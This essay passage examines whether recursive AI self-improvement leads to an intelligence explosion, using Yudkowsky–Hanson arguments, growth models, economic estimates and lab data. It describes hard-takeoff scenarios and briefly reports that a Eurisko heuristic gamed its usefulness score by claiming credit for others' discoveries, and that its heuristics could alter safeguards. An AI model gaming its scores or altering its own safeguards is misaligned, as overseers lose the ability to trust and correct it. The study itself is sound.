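*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes what is probably the nearest system to a seed AI. It is a coding agent, meaning a language model together with ordinary code that gives it tools and instructions. The agent proposes and writes a change to that code. The system then tests the new version on programming problems and keeps working versions in an archive, from which it picks the parents of later ones. In 80 rounds, the agent's success rate rose from 20% to 50% at fixing real software faults, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on exercises in several programming languages.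 The agent's changes to its code included better tools for editing files and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing among them.

However, the language model inside the agent and the procedure for selecting and testing new versions never changed, so the agent was improving its tools more than its intelligence. This resembles a middle phase on Yudkowsky's 2002 scale, in which the AI can always see plenty of small improvements but only the programmers can make it smart enough to see new kinds of improvement.

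In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari, Guo and colleagues (2025) let a model change its weights by training on study notes it wrote about a passage. After training on the passage alone, the model could answer 33.5% of questions about it without seeing the text. After the model had practiced writing useful notes, it could answer 47%. But as it took in more passages, it got worse on the earlier ones. The model learned to produce better content, which also counts a little against the original bet.

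In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released *autoresearch*, in which an AI agent edits the code that trains a small language model. The agent tests each change in a five-minute training run and keeps it if the model improves. In about two days it found about twenty changes that together cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 (2019) by about 11%. The agent was improving a much smaller model than itself, so the changes did not make the agent smarter.

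Google DeepMind did build an AI system that helped improve itself, though slowly. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses Gemini models to propose changes to programs and an automatic scorer to pick the best. One of these programs was part of the software that trains Gemini. The new version ran 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's whole training by 1%. The researchers called such gains moderate and said they took months to feed into the next version of the system.

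## Whether self-improvement runs away or dies out

A gain like AlphaEvolve's 1% cut to Gemini's training time matters much more if it leads to further gains. The FOOM forecast rests on the claim that self-improvement must either run away or die out, with almost no room in between.

### The protected level

In the post *Whence Your Abstractions?* (November 2008), Yudkowsky complained that Hanson had put self-improving AI in the same class as brains, farming and industry. He wrote that doing this is "very nearly to finish your thesis right there". He instead sorted the same history by whether the thing doing the optimizing can itself change.

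Natural selection produced cats, which are far more complicated than the cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection behind them. But cats do not redesign natural selection. In the same way, people invent sciences and machines but can't rewrite the brain they use to do it. Discovering Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, did not make its first discoverer think that way. Yudkowsky used the term "protected level" for the part that makes the improvements but is not changed by them.

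He thought a few inventions had reached the protected level after all. Cells, DNA and sex changed how natural selection works, and writing and science changed how people think, though not deeply. After each one, progress sped up. An AI that could rewrite all its own code would go much further. The machine's basic instructions and the laws of physics would stay fixed, but neither does any optimizing.

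Yudkowsky was willing to extend past trends to predict the effects of smaller changes. If drugs began to raise people's IQ by five points at a time, he could believe that the world economy would start to double about every seven years. He objected only to using the same method for a machine that rewrites itself.

On 1 December he divided the whole process into five levels, each of which shapes the ones below it.

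| Level | In people | Pace so far, according to Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive | Natural selection, which built the brain | Roughly constant |
| Cognitive | The brain's own algorithms, such as those for vision and memory | Improved over hundreds of millions of years, then roughly constant for the last ten thousand |
| Metaknowledge | Knowing how to find things out, as in science | Uneven, with a few major insights |
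| Knowledge | Knowing how gravity works | Roughly exponential, though he had doubts about this |
| Object | Building a bridge | Exponential or a little faster |

Suppose someone asks an AI to write a better method for storing and retrieving memories. That is an ordinary programming problem, at the bottom level of the table. But if the AI uses the old method for its own memory, it can install the new one in itself. Its work at the bottom level then changes the top level, a job that natural selection did for people.

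### Feeding the output back

Yudkowsky illustrated the effect of self-improvement with a bond that pays $10 a year. An owner who spends the money has received $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three, so the total grows linearly. An owner who uses each payment to buy more bonds earns compound interest, and the total grows exponentially.

Mathematically, he replaced y = f(t), where progress depends only on elapsed time, with dy/dt = f(y), where the rate of progress depends on how far the process has already got. For the bond, y = mt becomes dy/dt = my, whose solution is the exponential curve y = e^(mt).

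He had in mind a chain of such equations, in which selection improved brains, brains improved science, and science improved everything else. He doubted that anyone could solve the chain for a real AI, but he thought that connecting its end to its beginning would lead to one of two extremes: "From our perspective it should either flatline or FOOM." Steady growth would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns, a condition he called an "extremely narrow soft-takeoff keyhole".

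His own example does neither of these things. Compound interest keeps doubling at a constant rate for as long as the owner reinvests.

### The compiler and the uranium pile

Yudkowsky offered two precedents for self-improvement, and in both it died out. The simpler one is the optimizing compiler, which can speed itself up only once by compiling its own code. Compiling must not change what a program does, so the faster compiler should find exactly the same improvements as the original.

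He noticed an exception. If a compiler runs out of time before it has tried all its optimizations, a faster version will get through more of them. Suppose the first pass makes it 20% faster. It gets 20% more done on the next pass, which brings the total gain to 24%. The pass after that brings it to 24.8%, and the total never goes above 25%, because each gain is a fifth of the one before.

He called this ratio k, after the symbol in nuclear physics for the average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that go on to split another. Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor in a Chicago squash court in 1942 by piling up layers of graphite and uranium, and Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th layer and the 57th. After adding the 57th, the team pulled out the last control rod in stages. Each time, the radiation rose and then leveled off, until at one stage it kept climbing.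 At that point k was 1.0006, and the radiation doubled every two minutes. At 0.9994 the reaction would not have sustained itself, so a pile of 57 layers could behave very differently from one of 56.

Yudkowsky called the analogy inexact. Nobody can make the same improvement to the same line of code twice, so k for an AI could only be an average over many different improvements.

Improvements to a program also persist, whereas a neutron disappears when it splits an atom, and this difference matters more for his conclusion. When k is below 1, the total gain is the first gain divided by 1 − k. With a first gain of 20%, the compiler ends up 25% faster if k is 0.2, three times as fast as at the start if k is 0.9, and 21 times as fast if k is 0.99, yet all three count as flatlines.

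Even when k is below 1, the program can keep getting better for as long as programmers keep working on it, because each improvement they add leads to a series of smaller ones. Similarly, Fermi's readings leveled off above zero because uranium emits a few neutrons spontaneously and the pile multiplied them.

### Eurisko

The other precedent came closer to real self-improvement. Eurisko grew out of Lenat's earlier program AM (Automated Mathematician), which began with 115 ideas about sets and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as looking for extreme examples. According to the journalist Johnson's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), AM rediscovered arithmetic, prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture. After about 200 discoveries, the share of its ideas that were any good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%, and it started defining things like numbers that are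 both odd and even. Lenat decided that heuristics for sets did not suit numbers, so he designed Eurisko to work on its own heuristics too.

Eurisko became famous for winning at Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet on a budget of a trillion credits. After about 10,000 simulated battles, it produced a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, while most human players built about twenty agile ones. It won the American championship in 1981 and again in 1982, under changed rules. The organizers then said they would end the tournament if it won a third time. Johnson quotes Lenat's estimate that he deserved 60% of the credit for the first win and Eurisko 40%, because he had checked its results every morning and thrown out mistakes.

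The program was much worse at improving itself. Lenat's 1983 paper *EURISKO* reported that about 500 hours of work on mathematics had produced 11 valuable new heuristics, but no powerful ones specific to the subject. He had wanted Eurisko to modify the code that controlled it, but this "always resulted in bugs". Lenat also found that one new heuristic had risen almost to the top score for usefulness by waiting for other heuristics to make a valuable conjecture and then adding its own name to the list of discoverers. Yudkowsky considered Eurisko more recursive than either people or natural selection, but Lenat still had to add a small core of code that the rest of the system couldn't modify, because the heuristics could alter any other safeguard he wrote.

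He thought it stalled because it lacked insight. It changed its heuristics blindly or by simple rules, and once it had made the few good changes within reach, it had nothing left to do. Lenat put more weight on notation. When each heuristic consisted of long blocks of code, almost any small change ruined it. Over six years he broke the blocks up, from an average of 60 lines to three, and a high percentage of the changes began to work. Later he blamed the lack of common sense, which he called "the major bottleneck" in *When Will Machines Learn?*. He built Cyc to supply that common sense.

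If Lenat was right on either count, the strength of the feedback depended on things the program could not supply for itself, and he had already raised k once by hand. The 1983 paper describes results that were improving, so AM, whose decline Lenat measured, is the clearer case of a program running down. Eurisko's source code has been found after many years, and the online repository *EURISKO* explains how to run it, so it is now possible to check.

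### How narrow the keyhole is

These precedents support only the "flatline" half of the claim. A simple equation shows how wide the range is between a flatline and a FOOM. Let y be a system's ability, and suppose dy/dt is proportional to y raised to the power p. The exponent p measures how strongly ability feeds back into progress. If y starts at 1 and the first doubling takes a year, the results are as follows.

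| p | y after 5 years | y after 10 years | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 11 | Twice as long |
| 0.5 | 9 | 26 | 41% longer |
| 0.9 | 21 | 224 | 7% longer |
| 1 | 32 | 1,024 | The same |
| 1.1 | 59 | about 64,600 | 7% shorter |
| 1.2 | 183 | Infinite after about 7.7 years | 13% shorter |

When p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the times add up to a finite total, so the equation reaches infinity on a definite date. A real machine would run into physical limits first, but its growth up to that point could fairly be called FOOM. When p is exactly 1, ability grows like compound interest. For every value between 0 and 1, ability keeps rising forever, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Growth therefore neither stops nor explodes across a wide range of values.

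Growth never stops in the equation either, even when p is negative. For growth to stop, the available improvements have to run out, as they do for the compiler.

Yudkowsky could fairly answer that steady growth can still be fast. If the first doubling takes an hour instead of a year, a p of 0.5 makes the system 26 times as capable in ten hours, and people would have no more time to respond than they would in an explosion. But that hard takeoff would depend on the fast start, which needs its own argument because the feedback alone would not produce it.

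Yudkowsky also expected an AI's progress to be bumpy, with sudden insights and bottlenecks, and he thought that feedback would amplify even small bumps. Whether it would also depends on p. Suppose one of two otherwise identical systems starts out twice as capable as the other. If p is 0.5, it is only 17% ahead after ten years. If p is 1, it is still twice as capable, and its relative lead grows only if p is above 1.

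A more recent model, in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026), defines a counterpart of k for the whole system of people, laboratories and machines that produces AI. This counterpart is the ratio of the boost that better AI gives to research to the rate at which further progress gets harder. If the ratio is above 1, a small extra gain grows from one development cycle to the next, and if it is below 1, the gain shrinks. When both quantities are constant and there is no delay, the model reduces to the equation above, and a ratio of 1 corresponds to a p of 1.

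Progress in the model continues below the threshold, and it can be rapid if people put in enough money and computing power. A runaway can also end. Burtsev considers a case in which each approach to AI has a frontier and research gets harder as it gets closer to that frontier. In one example, difficulty rises five times as fast at 80% of the way to the frontier as at the start. Feedback that was easily strong enough at first may then be too weak, unless someone discovers a new approach. The numbers are illustrative, but growth in this case accelerates for a while and then slows down, a possibility that "flatline or FOOM" leaves out.

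### What evolution was supposed to rule out

The dichotomy therefore also needs the premise that p does not lie between 0 and 1, and Yudkowsky had an argument for it. Under his rule for feeding output back, if progress has grown in proportion to t^p, then dy/dt is proportional to y^p. If progress under a constant push has been linear, p is 1, and if it has been accelerating, p is above 1. Only a history of slowing progress puts p between 0 and 1, in the middle of the table.

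When people asked whether each further step in self-improvement might take exponentially more work, Yudkowsky pointed to human evolution. He argued that natural selection had acted on human ancestors with roughly constant force and had produced human intelligence without exponentially growing delays. It did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*, and the human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of human size.

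He admitted a loophole: deliberate design might meet diminishing returns even though blind evolution had not. He found this contrived, and wondered why anyone who believed it would expect returns to diminish at about the human level rather than far above it.

His evidence is weaker than he made it sound. Calling the progress linear requires a scale for measuring brains, and he didn't have one. He allowed that selection for intelligence may have grown stronger among recent human ancestors, in which case a steady pace could hide diminishing returns. Hindsight also biases the evidence, because only a species whose ancestors kept getting more intelligent could study the question, and most other animal lineages show no such trend. Even if he described the record correctly, "linear or mildly accelerating" covers both a p of 1 and a p of 1.2, and only the second leads to an explosion.

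Yudkowsky made much the same objection to the economists. Some of their growth models assume that new ideas come from combining old ones, say three at a time. A hundred ideas then allow 161,700 combinations, more than anyone could explore, so growth depends on the number of people exploring them. He pointed out that any theory with more ideas than people to exploit them would fit the data equally well. The evolutionary record leaves p just as uncertain, and researchers have since tried to measure it more directly.

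### Hanson's test against history

In June 2008 Hanson had already tried to test the theory, which he called "meta-level determinism". He took it to mean that the arrival of a new optimizer, such as natural selection or human culture, should affect growth most, followed by changes to an existing optimizer, such as sex or science, and then by ordinary inventions.

History did not fit this ranking well. Hanson listed five dramatic events in the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first multicellular animals 0.6 billion years ago. Perhaps two of the five changed how natural selection works, and none introduced a new optimizer. More recently, growth rates had jumped by similar amounts with the first humans, farming and industry, although the theory seemed to predict that the first jump would be by far the largest. Hanson also doubted that writing had led to farming,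 since few early farmers could write and what people wrote did not help them farm. He thought industry owed more to networks of specialists than to scientific thinking, which had appeared in many times and places without much effect.

Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was reading too much into what he had written, and that farming had not occurred to him as a major innovation. In November he added that he wanted to measure how fast useful information accumulates, and that population and output were poor guides to this. For example, a new kind of wolf that is 20% better at hunting but needs 10% more energy may replace the old kind and leave fewer wolves overall.

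The point about wolves is correct, but it makes the theory hard to test, because nobody has a record of how fast useful information accumulated. Hanson asked why a change at the protected level should be expected to cause a speedup in the future if such changes had not caused the speedups of the past. Yudkowsky answered that the future would contain a kind of feedback that the past did not. That may be true, but then the past can't provide much evidence for it. Hanson's own evidence is also thin, because a handful of events billions of years apart could fit many theories.

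Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about which kinds of feedback count. Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, had planned in the 1960s to build tools that would help his team build better tools. Yudkowsky argued that Engelbart didn't take over the world because k was below 1. A computer might make people 10% better at some tasks, he said, but a mouse "doesn't run off and write better mice". The result might have been different if each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. Hanson thought 10% was absurdly low for modern office work. Yudkowsky replied that only the gains used to make better tools mattered.

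In the comment where he disputed the 10%, Hanson also asked why only changes to the mind should count as recursive. Many past innovations had let people improve things they previously could not, which made further improvements possible, yet the growth rate had hardly ever changed. This is probably his best evidence on the question, and a steady growth rate corresponds to a p close to 1.

### Ngo and the messy middle

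In 2021 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, and Yudkowsky revisited the argument in a written conversation. Ngo thought Yudkowsky had concentrated on one powerful abstraction, optimization applied to itself, and paid too little attention to how messy such abstractions become in the real world. In particular, Ngo expected a good deal of progress in AI before self-improvement took over.

Yudkowsky replied that messiness doesn't help a forecaster who can't say how it will change the outcome. Ngo said that it predictably shifts the outcome away from cases where the clean abstraction applies.

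Yudkowsky conceded that in 2008 he had not considered that developers might get powerful AI simply by using thousands of specialized chips, with no self-improvement. But he saw this as a second route to powerful AI and did not think it refuted his argument about self-improvement. He compared himself to a company that worries about whether its app can handle a million users and then fails because it can't hire enough programmers to write the app. Yudkowsky accepted Ngo's reply that anyone who forecasts from such an argument also assumes that nothing else will matter more, and that this assumption turns "a correct argument about the wrong subject matter into an incorrect argument".

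Yudkowsky also said he had only ever meant that self-improvement would take AI from human level to far beyond it, not that it would get AI to human level. This doesn't quite fit the nightmare case he described in 2008, in which a mind duller than its programmers reaches a k above 1 and climbs to the level of a very smart human by itself.

Ngo's objection applies most clearly to the stage AI development has since gone through. The self-compiling compiler is a closed loop on a single machine, and Eurisko was nearly one. Modern AI development relies on researchers, chips, data and money from outside, and self-improvement accounts for only part of its progress. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1% without stalling or starting a FOOM, and Gemini kept improving mainly for other reasons.

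## How strong the feedback is when measured

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) turned his argument with Hanson into a question that people might answer with evidence: if a mind uses some of its thinking to get more computers, faster ones or better algorithms, how much additional thinking does it get back? He called this the problem of "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and left it open. He wanted each side to write down the return curves it believed in and to say which ones history had already ruled out.

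He described three cases, again using the k of nuclear physics:

- In a "fizzle", k is below 1. Each equal step in ability takes exponentially more computing power, so an AI that does w units of work on itself gains only about log(w), and reinvesting that gain adds almost nothing. Millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would get little more done than one.
- In a "combustion", k is slightly above 1. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades while people reinvested what they discovered, and AIs would gradually raise the rate. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
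- In an "explosion", k is well above 1 and the returns come quickly, because an AI can improve its own equivalent of a brain without waiting for a new chip factory first.

The speed of the returns matters as much as their size. About 0.6% of the neutrons in Fermi's pile came late, from the decay of fission fragments, and the pile could not have sustained itself without them, so the radiation took two minutes to double. If prompt neutrons alone had given the same k of 1.0006, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Most of the later work has been about the size of the returns, which economists already had a way to measure.

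### Research that produces researchers

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a model of research that comes down to one equation:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the stock of ideas, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β is above 0 because researchers find the easy ideas first, as in Thorstad's fishing pond analogy. If L stays the same, the growth rate of A falls as A rises, which fits the record in industries from farming to semiconductors.

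In models of AI, A usually stands for algorithmic efficiency, which is high when a developer needs little computing power to reach a given level of ability. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that between 2019 and 2026 better algorithms cut the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2 by a factor of 700. Now suppose that AI can do research as well as people. Doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A, and the equation becomes:

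dA/dt ∝ A^(1 + λ − β)

The new exponent is the p of the earlier equation, split into two parts that researchers can estimate separately. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β. If λ is 0.6, for example, p is 1.2 when β is 0.4 and 0.9 when β is 0.7.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that this models a "labour explosion", in which the AIs become more numerous but no more intelligent. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because the same researchers could also work on making AI smarter.

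### Fifteen percent a point

Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, don't assume that AI already equals human researchers. They ask whether better AI speeds up research enough for progress to keep accelerating while the number of people and the amount of computing power stay fixed. This happens if three numbers multiply to more than 1:

1. The return to research, meaning the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency grows when research effort grows by 1%.
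2. The response of research effort to more capable AI.
3. The response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency.

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points on that scale. Almost no evidence exists on how research effort responds to better AI, so they calculate how large the response would have to be, and find that one more point on the index must raise research effort by at least 15%.

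The 15% is based on labs having had to triple their research effort every year to triple efficiency. For AI to supply that increase on its own, a gain of seven points has to triple the effort, so each point has to raise it by a little over 15%, compounded.

The researchers then estimated how much each point has recently added to engineers' productivity. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with the coding agent Claude Code. Nobody had clearly shown by then that such tools made engineers faster, and one influential experiment found that they made programmers slower. In April 2026 Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, but reaching the threshold would have taken about a tenfold gain.

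Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably not yet strong enough to make AI progress accelerate by itself, although it appears to be getting stronger. They think the engineers' estimate is too high. Even a true fourfold gain for engineers would produce a smaller gain in research, because research also needs chips. However, the 9% figure is an average over more than a year, and the latest points were probably worth more than the first.

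The threshold is also uncertain. The researchers list one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold. With everything else unchanged, that lowers the threshold to about 7%, so 9% is enough. Another estimate, of 2.5-fold growth, raises it to about 18%. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing going to internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months, so research effort may also have started to grow much faster than the researchers assumed. That would lower the return to research and raise the threshold. The best available guess therefore falls within the range of uncertainty about the threshold, which makes "not yet" a weak conclusion.

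The paper's second, rougher method gives some support to the same conclusion. Older data suggest that one point of capability is worth about as much to a lab as 15% to 30% more copies of the AI. For a one-point gain to raise total research effort by 15%, running copies of the AI would have to account for between half and all of the lab's research spending. No lab publishes the share it spends on this.

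Progress could pass the threshold and later fall back below it. The parts of training that AI doesn't improve can become a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad described, and some of the parts it does improve have little room for improvement. For example, chip software that already runs at 50% of the maximum possible speed can only get twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, mostly in work that a computer can check with little computation. They also think AI could improve rapidly at optimizing algorithms while improving more slowly at most other jobs.

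### Whether a shortage of chips can stop it

Researchers usually have to test an idea for a better algorithm, and tests need chips. Whether more thinking can make up for a shortage of chips depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose labor and computing power matter equally at the start, and a lab gets a hundred times as many researchers but no more chips. If σ is 2, its research effort rises about thirtyfold. If σ is 0.5, the effort does not quite double, and adding more researchers will never get it past double.

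Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this means for an explosion driven by software alone. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires λ to exceed β, as stated earlier. If σ is below 1, additional AI researchers eventually stop helping, and growth can explode only if old ideas make new ones so much easier to find that a fixed team of humans would have caused an explosion anyway. Whitfill and Wu consider this possibility fairly implausible, as does nearly everyone who has studied the history of research.

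They estimated σ at 2.58 from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the labs responded by using far more of it per employee, so the two inputs are probably easy to substitute for each other.

Whitfill and Wu then assumed instead that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. Such experiments became more expensive as models grew, even though each unit of computing became cheaper. Under this assumption, they estimated σ at −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The same 27 observations therefore support an explosion or rule it out, depending on which assumption is used.

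The data are poor, though better data might not have helped. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and some of the wages come from job postings. Whitfill and Wu also had no record of how much computing went to research each year, so they assumed it was always a third of what went to training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. Getting the ratio wrong by a constant factor would not affect the estimates of σ, but if the ratio changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong, and the one based on large experiments could be badly wrong.

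The more favorable estimate is also less reliable than it looks, because σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing another way. They describe the result as qualitatively similar, but when σ is below 1, a shortage of chips eventually stops the process.

If small experiments can predict what will work in large models, a clever researcher needs fewer chips. There is some evidence that they can't fully do so. Algorithms seem to have improved faster for large training runs than for small ones, so part of what people count as better algorithms may help only if the runs keep growing.

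Labs behave as if chips are scarce. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how agents have changed research at the company, describes new security restrictions that OpenAI placed on work with its Astra model in August. In the following week, the computing power going to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting.

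### The time one cycle takes

The equations so far treat progress as continuous, with every small gain immediately helping to produce the next. Ord accounts for the delay in each trip around the loop, from one AI to the better one it helps to build, which he calls the generation time.

Ord shows that if improvement comes in steps of a fixed length, ability no longer becomes infinite on a definite date, even with a p above 1. Only a finite number of steps fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be very fast. If each step adds the square of the current ability, a system that starts at 1 goes to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million on the next step.

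For growth to become infinite in a finite time, the steps must shorten so quickly that their lengths add up to a finite total. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, gave an example in 1985. Suppose AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. Because they run on those computers, the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. Infinitely many doublings then fit into four years.

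Ord thinks any real cycle is highly unlikely to keep shortening like this. An AI can rewrite the code that surrounds it in seconds, but a better way of training large models takes months to develop, and a successor to the machines that print today's chips could take decades. The quickest cycles improve only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so they soon run out of improvements. He thinks growth could plausibly speed up while the cycles are getting shorter, settle into a much faster exponential once they can't get any shorter, and finally level off.

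This is a better argument against a literal singularity than against FOOM. Ord himself says that if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, the world would get a decade of progress every year, and many of the dangers would follow.

Ord's argument also limits what a threshold like 15% can show. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, progress would clearly be accelerating, yet the pattern could continue forever without capability ever becoming infinite. No measurement over a limited range can prove or rule out an explosion, because the feedback may be stronger or weaker later. Ord still counts strong feedback as some evidence, and he suggests requiring labs to report their generation times. Cunningham and colleagues make a similarly modest claim for their own calculation, which concerns whether progress is accelerating now.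 They reserve "intelligence explosion" for infinite capability in finite time, which on Ord's account is much harder to reach than their threshold.

### What agents do inside a lab

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how much research AI agents do. Before June 2026, its agents worked fewer hours than the people in its research organization. By mid-August, they were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. A second OpenAI report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, gave a figure of $2,400 a day. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) put the heaviest users' bills at up to $23,000 a day.

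According to the November report, agents working without help in October completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

These figures are good evidence that AI now does a substantial amount of the work of AI research and that its share is rising quickly. The feedback loop also depends on how much sooner or better the next model arrives as a result, and the figures are much weaker evidence of that.

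Doubling agents' success rate, for instance, does not necessarily double the pace of research. If tasks of this kind take up half of a researcher's time, and the researcher spends no time on the ones an agent completes, going from 23% to 46% would make the researcher about 15% faster. The actual effect could be larger or smaller, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over. They may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress, or mostly give them tasks that agents already do well.

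According to the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning accounted for a tiny part of what the agents wrote. Each researcher was running more experiments, but OpenAI also had many more chips, so the agents can't account for the whole increase. OpenAI warned that the overall pace of research probably won't rise as fast as these numbers, since the work that is hardest to automate will increasingly delay the rest.

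Attempts to measure productivity directly give widely different results. Technical workers in an early 2026 survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's engineers said it made them four times as productive. The amount of code that each Anthropic engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and mid-2026, although more code does not necessarily mean more progress. None of these figures can be used directly in the condition for acceleration, which depends on how much one further gain in capability adds to research.

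A lab could measure that by giving similar teams the same chips, randomly assigning each team a newer or an older model, and comparing how much the teams improve their algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues propose a randomized trial of roughly this kind. They also want labs to publish how much of their research spending goes to people, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

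### What researchers expected

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with researchers in the field about what they thought would happen. Of the 182 researchers invited, 25 agreed, and the interviews took place in August and September 2025. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

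Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen expected roughly the same sequence, with AI first getting very good at programming and then gradually taking over research. Only two clearly dismissed the idea of recursive self-improvement. But 16 of the interviews also contain technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven people mentioned limits on computing power and five mentioned data.

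People at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Those at the companies had watched AI improve quickly firsthand, and some said that earlier objections had turned out wrong. Both groups also had reasons for their views besides the evidence. The more skeptical participants noted that companies have investors to impress, and academics described a culture that rewards criticism, in which talk of an intelligence explosion can make a person look like a crackpot.

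Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out research from deciding what is worth trying, and often expected the deciding to be harder for AI. OpenAI's figures on planning fit that expectation. But the gap may not last. By April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in a comparison by the company, up from 50% for its 2025 models.

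The interviews can't show how common any of these opinions are. Most invited researchers did not take part, and ten of those who did came through personal contacts or recommendations. One author developed the categories alone, and Claude sorted participants into some of them. Field and colleagues present the results as a description of the arguments people make. The forecasts are also dated, because the researchers spoke before agents did much of the work that OpenAI later measured.

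### The claim that there is no evidence

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argued in late November that 60 years after Good's paper, nobody had observed an intelligence explosion or anything leading up to one. Experiments in self-improvement made small gains for one or two cycles and then stalled. People had conceived every major advance in AI design. Progress followed smooth curves and was getting more expensive. Annual research spending had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

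The MMLU figures are weak evidence of diminishing returns because scores can't exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as models approached that limit. Ord describes the same problem in reverse. If a system's error rate falls steadily to zero, the average time between its errors goes to infinity, even though the system has only stopped making errors on one kind of task.

El Louadi's curve of smooth progress has a worse flaw. El Louadi calculated it from the growth in computing power, using a standard formula for how well models should perform, rather than from the measured performance of successive models. The formula has no term for AI's contribution to research, so the curve would have been smooth whether or not AI had begun to speed up its own development.

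Self-improvement can keep feeding back even as problems get harder, because research effort can grow faster than their difficulty. The claim that self-improvement always stalls after a cycle or two was already too strong in 2025, given that the Darwin Gödel Machine ran for 80 rounds.

The data from 2026 weaken some of El Louadi's claims. Nobody has yet shown a loop that sustains its own acceleration, and the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that there wasn't one by mid-2026. But the parts of such a loop now exist. El Louadi's point about human control has held up better, since people at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028.

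## Why the jump was placed near human level

Human-level ability has no special place in the growth equations. In principle, runaway self-improvement could begin in a system less intelligent than a mouse, or only in one far more intelligent than any living scientist. Yudkowsky expected the real explosion at about the human level, partly because of what had happened to human ancestors and partly because of what an AI would need to understand before it could redesign itself.

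### Chimpanzees and the last gear

Humans and chimpanzees share 95% of their DNA, according to Yudkowsky's post "Hard Takeoff" of 2 December 2008. Human brains are three or four times as large, but their anatomy is much the same. Yet humans have been to the moon, while chimpanzees have little technology. Yudkowsky thought this hinted that general intelligence is like a machine that "becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added". If so, someone building a mind might go from mediocre to amazing results with a few final changes.

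Yudkowsky made a similar argument in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Natural selection had worked on human ancestors fairly steadily for millions of years, and their brains had grown gradually. Then, a few tens of thousands of years ago, they crossed some threshold and became far more effective. An AI might make the same kind of leap while programmers were still doing all the work, so the argument doesn't depend on self-improvement.

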